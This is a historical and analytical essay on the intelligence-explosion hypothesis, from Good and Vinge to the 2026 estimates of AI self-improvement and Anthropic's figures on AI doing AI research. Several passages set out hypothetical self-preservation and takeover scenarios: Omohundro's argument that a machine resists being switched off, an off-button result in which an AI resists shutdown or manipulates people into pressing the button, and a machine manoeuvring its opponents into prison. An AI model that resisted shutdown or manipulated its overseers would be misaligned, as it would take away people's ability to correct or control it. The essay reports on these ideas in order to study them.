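Most of the ideas in Vinge's essay were old. Turing had expected machines to take control, Wright had compared people with an ape who couldn't foresee a cathedral, and Moravec had drawn the trend line. Vinge's main innovation was to define the event by greater-than-human intelligence, whatever its source, and to treat it as the limit of useful prediction. Good had mentioned only in passing that it would be difficult to foresee what machines would do, but Vinge named his essay after that difficulty.

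His evidence for this limit came partly from his own trade, science fiction. Writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to a time after the Singularity. This is evidence that it's hard to write convincing characters who are cleverer than their author, but it's weaker evidence about prediction in general, since a novelist needs details and a government may need only the broad outcome. Vinge went on to describe minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate at varying rates, much as Moravec had in 1976, so he didn't treat the wall as completely opaque.

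Vinge also made the claim depend less on Good's loop. His essay includes the loop, but in the *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, he called his own vision "very narrow". He said that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, making machines smarter than any human will be only a small leap, and that leap alone will end the human era. This version requires only one step past the human level, so the gains don't have to compound.

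## What later writers took from the early texts, 1993 to 2026

Vinge's later version of the Singularity needed only one step beyond the human level, but most of the writers who followed him went back to Good's longer chain of machines designing better machines. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that few people had appreciated Good's paper when it appeared. He thought the discussion since then had mostly taken place outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops. A few years later, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat wrote in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that discussions of the Singularity rarely leave out Good's paragraph.

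### Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the word popular, relied least on Good's argument. Like Moravec, he based his forecasts on growth curves. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes how he treated biological evolution, technology and computing as examples of a single trend and projected it forward. According to Burden, he expected 20,000 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century and a Singularity in 2045. Such a curve gives a date, which Good's argument can't do, but it doesn't explain why the pace should change once machines do the designing. Armstrong and his colleagues had volunteers check Kurzweil's predictions from 1999, which did surprisingly well, though Kurzweil's own scoring of them was very inaccurate.

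Yudkowsky also started from a curve of rising computer speed. In a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes, human-level machines double their speed after two years, then one year, then six months. He expected a Singularity by 2021. He later marked the article obsolete, but kept the idea of machines improving themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits him with popularising, and perhaps coining, the term "recursive self-improvement" in work that extended Good's argument.

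Yudkowsky's larger contribution was to the problem that Good had covered with the word "docile". In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute to build safe advanced AI. Burden describes Yudkowsky's default scenario, in which the first superhuman machine able to modify itself could gain almost absolute physical power, so its makers would have to get its aims right beforehand. Yudkowsky first proposed a machine whose main goal was to become friendlier, by correcting its idea of friendliness as it learned. He then proposed that the machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. Burden points out that this leaves open how much agreement is enough. The second proposal also resembles Good's 1982 suggestion that a machine might work out the ethics for itself.

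The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom turned the loop into a question about rates. Intelligence grows at a speed equal to the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Suppose the machine supplies the effort, in proportion to its own intelligence:

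- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount each year.
- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential.

Good's "unquestionably" rules out the second case without an argument.

Bostrom also built on an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who pointed out that a machine can't achieve its goal, whatever it is, once someone has switched it off. This supplies the motive missing from Good's 1970 story of a machine that manoeuvres its opponents into prison. Burden describes a later result about machines with an off button. A machine that values being switched off too little will resist, one that values it too much will try to make people press the button, and one that is indifferent has a reason to take large risks.

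### What the quotations leave out

Vinge had quoted Good's paragraph with its last clause, the condition that the machine be docile, and Burden also includes that clause. The quotations in Chalmers and History of Information stop just before it. Cunningham and his co-authors quote only the words about better machines and the intelligence explosion.

Omitting Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control does little harm in a paper about growth rates, and Chalmers discusses control at length later in his article. The omission matters more in a reference entry, which may be the only place a reader encounters Good. That reader would see the claim that people need never invent anything again, but not that it depended on a condition nobody knew how to meet.

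Barrat names a second omission, the paper's opening sentence, where Good claims that human survival depends on building the machine early. Readers who see neither omitted sentence miss that Good thought the machine necessary and possibly uncontrollable, and his argument about technology seems to come from someone with no stake in the result.

Later writers have almost entirely dropped the theory of the brain that fills most of Good's paper. Barrat comes closest to restoring it. He cites a 1996 interview in which Good told a former student, David Banks, that studying neural networks had moved him to write the paper. The omission is understandable, since the explosion argument doesn't need the theory, but it makes Good seem more abstract than he was. He was proposing a particular kind of machine, a very large network that learns, and systems of roughly that kind have since made his argument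 topical again.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

In 1998 the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. Writing in the third person, he recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, placed it in the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He compared people to lemmings and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

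The evidence for this is a single document. According to Barrat, nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and probably only Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for thirty years, knew it existed. When Barrat visited her after Good's death in 2009, she told him from memory that Good had changed his mind, then found the paper and gave him a copy. Her memory and the document agree, but both reached Barrat through her. Barrat also gets some details wrong. He gives Good's year of birth as 1915 instead of 1916, and says IBM asked Good to assess the perceptron in 1960, although Good had lectured on it at IBM in December 1958. Still, there is no particular reason to doubt the passage, since Barrat quotes it at length and a written statement by Good is much better evidence than a friend's recollection.

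It is less clear how much Good changed his mind. His warnings of 1959 and 1970 show that he had never been simply an optimist, although Barrat had grouped him with optimists such as Kurzweil and calls the passage a U-turn. By 1998 he seems to have moved from thinking that the outcome could be good or bad to suspecting that it would be bad. He gave up the hope expressed in the opening sentence, but in the quoted passage he does not withdraw the argument that machines would design better machines. His new reason for pessimism, rivalry between nations, is the one Cade had given in 1966.

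### One tradition or several beginnings

Burden tells the history as a single story in which Turing, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil speculate, Yudkowsky and Bostrom make the speculation more rigorous, and an academic discipline follows. lukeprog also sees continuity but credits many people rather than a few great men. Different people may instead have had the same idea independently, or later writers may have looked for predecessors and arranged them in a line.

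Writers after 1993 cite one another, which is good evidence of a tradition. Vinge and Yudkowsky both quote Good, and Chalmers cites all three, along with Solomonoff. The evidence for earlier connections is much patchier. Turing named Butler, but no such evidence links Good to Campbell, and Chalmers mentions Campbell's *The Last Evolution* only as an antecedent.

People can also read a text without taking up its argument. The group that met at Lake Como in 1972 had Good's paper on its reading list but, as far as Powell's account shows, talked about other dangers.

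Solomonoff and Yudkowsky seem to have arrived independently at the idea that each round of machine improvement takes less time than the last. Solomonoff worked it out with equations in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in 1996. Chalmers presents the two versions together without suggesting that Yudkowsky had read Solomonoff. Anyone who combines a fixed doubling time with machines that do the doubling will get the same series, so the resemblance is very weak evidence of influence.

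Later writers clearly drew some of the links to early texts in retrospect. lukeprog's timeline describes a 1947 story as an example of "perverse instantiation" and a 1977 novel as containing a "treacherous turn". Both terms come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which hadn't yet been published. Searching old books for the items on a modern list makes the books seem to lead up to it. The timeline omits Good's plan for a single oracle under the United Nations, presumably because nobody took it up.

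In the comments below the timeline, Wei Dai, another contributor to the site, doubted that the history was worth the effort, since it didn't help anyone decide what to do. lukeprog replied that it reduces hero worship and helps people judge how often thinkers reach these conclusions independently. He had also hoped to find a forgotten good idea, but hadn't. Later writers may have already absorbed everything of value, or he may have recognised as good only the ideas he already knew.

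Up to the 1980s, several people probably arrived at parts of the idea separately, often without knowing of one another. After 1993, a group of writers who did read one another probably adopted Good as their founder first and added the other early writers later. Recent historical research supports this account of the earlier period. In work from 2024, for example, Taylor found a 1926 magazine story that hardly anyone in the later discussion had mentioned.

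### Chalmers's version of the argument

In his paragraph, Good asserted his conclusion in three sentences. Chalmers spent much of a long article on the steps between them. The article drew 26 commentaries, and Chalmers published a reply to them. The Australian National University's record of the article lists 427 citations.

He distinguishes three levels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than any person. AI++, or superintelligence, exceeds the cleverest person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

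1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long, which he takes to mean within centuries.
2. Extension: once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Amplification: once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.

Each premise holds unless a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention gets in the way. Chalmers calls these obstacles "defeaters."

Good had assumed that people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities. Chalmers gives two reasons to think they could. The first is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. He admits that every approach to AI had so far proved surprisingly hard.

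The second premise replaces Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would cost only twice as much as an ordinary one. Chalmers argues that if people make the first AI by a method they can easily improve, such as a learning procedure, they can improve the method and get AI+. Simulating a brain isn't such a method, because a more accurate simulation is still only as clever as the brain. Neither is human reproduction, which makes human-level intelligence but which parents can't adjust to make geniuses. That explains what was wrong with Bowden's joke that people already make brains "by the usual method".

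For the third premise, Chalmers supposes that the first AI+ exceeds its creator by some amount, and that every later machine can make a successor that exceeds it by at least as much. Good's reasoning worked for only one step, and Chalmers explicitly states the proportionality thesis, which is needed to repeat it.

He also argues that the thesis needn't hold forever, or for every kind of machine. Suppose superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence on some suitable scale. If each machine is 1.5 times as intelligent as its maker, 12 generations are enough. If each is only 1.1 times as intelligent, it takes 49. A finite series is far easier to believe than an endless one, though 12 successful generations is still a lot to assume about machines nobody has built.

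Good's argument still leaves a gap between outdoing any single person and outdoing a whole team. Chalmers says that, by definition, the first AI+ will be more intelligent than its creator, but this isn't true by definition if the creator is a company with a thousand engineers.

Chalmers's version without the word "intelligence" has turned out to be the most useful part, because it shows that machines' ability to program might grow explosively while their ability to cure diseases or make peace hardly changed. Good had ruled this out by defining his machine as better than people at every intellectual activity.

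Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was the motivation of people or machines. He once asked staff and cadets at West Point whether the American government might prevent such research. They agreed that it wouldn't, because another country would then get there first. Good had reached much the same conclusion in 1998.

A critic who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk complained, in an article for the technology think tank IEET, that Chalmers refused to define his three levels and gave no reasons for his premises. Chalmers's published article defines the levels and gives reasons for the premises. But it can't show that the proportionality thesis is true, and most of the later criticism has focused on that thesis.

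### Whether improvements get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on "implausible growth assumptions". In the version that a journal accepted, Thorstad more cautiously calls them "undersupported", which means that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't made their case but leaves open whether somebody else could.

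Chalmers's main reply to the worry about diminishing returns was that a small advantage in ability can make a large difference to the product. His example was Turing, who was not enormously better at design than other people, yet helped to create the computer while they created nothing comparable. But other people in several countries were also building computers in the 1940s. Much of the difference came from being in the right field when the parts and ideas were ready, and a self-improving machine won't necessarily have that advantage at every step.

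Thorstad had also cited chess and weather prediction, where faster hardware brought only linear gains. According to the Global Priorities Institute summary, if those were the wrong tests, nobody had offered a better one that did improve exponentially. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has since offered one, which measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, gives some of the results. The company's Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute software tasks in March 2024. A model released a year later managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and one released a year after that managed twelve-hour tasks.

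That answers the challenge to find a measure, but it doesn't settle the argument, because companies were spending more on computing and researchers throughout those two years. The gains therefore don't show what the machines could have achieved alone.

Diminishing returns don't settle it either. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard economic model of research in which

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

*A* is the efficiency of AI methods, measured by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. *L* is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much additional researchers help, and β measures how quickly new discoveries get harder. By one estimate, *A* rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, doubling about every nine months.

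With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(−β). If β is above zero, progress slows. This is the familiar case, and is why industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate.

If machines do all the research, and doubling the efficiency of the methods lets the same chips run twice as many of these machines, then *L* grows along with *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β, even though every discovery is harder than the last. This condition is usually written as *r* > 1, where *r* is the ratio λ/β. Solomonoff had no data to determine whether it holds.

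In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and twenty others, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, published a paper that estimates *r*. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the paper. A Chinese news report, 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, gives the central estimates as about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If machines did all the work and such returns continued, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

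These estimates are the best answer so far to Thorstad's complaint about missing support. But they come from years in which people did the research and computing power grew quickly. Cunningham and colleagues observe that progress in methods has historically depended on that growth. If some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers came from bigger computers, the true *r* is lower, and it wouldn't have to be much lower to fall below 1.

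### Bottlenecks and the length of each round

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that most useful improvements are small and come from many people across the economy, so one machine or project is unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. He accepted that growth could become very fast. In his model, larger brains, hunting, farming and industry each brought a new era of faster growth, and AI is a likely cause of the next one.

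Armstrong and colleagues tested that model by imagining small changes to history. For example, if Europe had had little coal, industry might have come much later. The pattern therefore seems to depend on accidents, which makes it a poor guide to dates. This criticism does not address Hanson's point about how improvements spread, which is important to anyone who expects a single machine to take over.

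Other critics emphasise the parts of the work that machines can't speed up. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls such frictions "structural, not incidental", in reply to people who admit that bottlenecks exist but assume that clever enough systems will find a way around them. Cunningham and colleagues use a model that includes several bottlenecks. Research might run short of human judgement, computing power for experiments, or good data. Any of these shortages would weaken the self-improvement loop just when it seemed to be getting stronger.

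Time is another limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study, shows that growth can't reach infinity by a definite date unless the time needed for each cycle of self-improvement rapidly shrinks towards zero. It also identifies kinds of growth that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity. Some work also can't be divided, so a million artificial researchers can run a million experiments at once, but a three-month experiment still takes them three months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Phil Trammell, who argued in July 2026 that such limits could delay a singularity even after machines had taken over research.

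These objections are strong against infinite growth but much weaker against a short, sharp acceleration. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes roughly this position, arguing that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could change AI systems enough, in a short time, to matter for safety. Hinton and his co-authors' argument doesn't depend on infinite growth either. They define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less, and, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they accept that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate or diminishing returns could prevent it.

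### AI systems that work on AI

Good had no self-improving machine to examine, and Lenat's program mostly broke its own code when modifying it. By 2026 AI companies were using their models to build the next ones, and nearly all the published figures on this came from the companies themselves.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026, from a few percent before February 2025 | Anthropic | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |
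| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic | Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain |
| Research staff's output with AI, by their own estimate | 4 times as much (median of 130 people) | Anthropic | People tend to overestimate this |
| Speed-up of a small training program | From about 3 times to about 52 times in a year | Anthropic | Not a speed-up of real training |
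| AI research and development done by AI with only high-level supervision | 26% in August 2026, from 1% five months earlier | Anthropic, as given by GovAI | Anthropic's own models rated the work |

The last figure has attracted the most attention, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic's research now goes much faster. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, the research would take 74 percent as long, which is about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic makes the same general point with Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a job that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. For example, as Claude wrote more code, people couldn't review it quickly enough.

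Two of Anthropic's experiments come closer to the skill that Good's loop needs. In one, a team of Claude agents worked on the open problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, though their solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Ashby's amplifier had divided the work in the same way, with people supplying the test and the machine searching for something that passed it.

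The other experiment tested judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction and asked several models what they would have done next. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64 percent of the time. But in a further 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. Another Claude model judged both sets.

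Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether this would lead to a runaway. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. They calculated that the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9 percent since programmers began using AI agents. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain per point makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at 15 percent.

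The loop exists, but on this estimate it isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. The 9 percent figure is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which are probably too generous, but it has been rising. The paper doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and it stresses the uncertainty in both the data and the model.

The 9 percent figure and the estimate of *r* in the paper by Hinton and others could both be right, because the estimate concerns a future in which machines do all the research, while the 9 percent concerns a present in which people still do most of it. If both are right, the loop would be weak until automation was nearly complete and then become strong quite quickly. That would give little warning, which is one reason Hinton and his co-authors want governments to prepare before an acceleration begins.

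Two papers from October 2026 describe what better evidence would look like. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good as describing a feedback process that may include people, AI systems and computers together, and warns that greater use of AI in research doesn't by itself show that such a process is sustaining itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test. To pass, a system must help produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue from one system to the next. The paper adds that improvements can come faster even while each one takes more work, if more researchers or machines work at once.

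None of Anthropic's published figures meets that test, because none measures how much work each new model took to produce compared with the one before. Companies could supply much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their methods are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.
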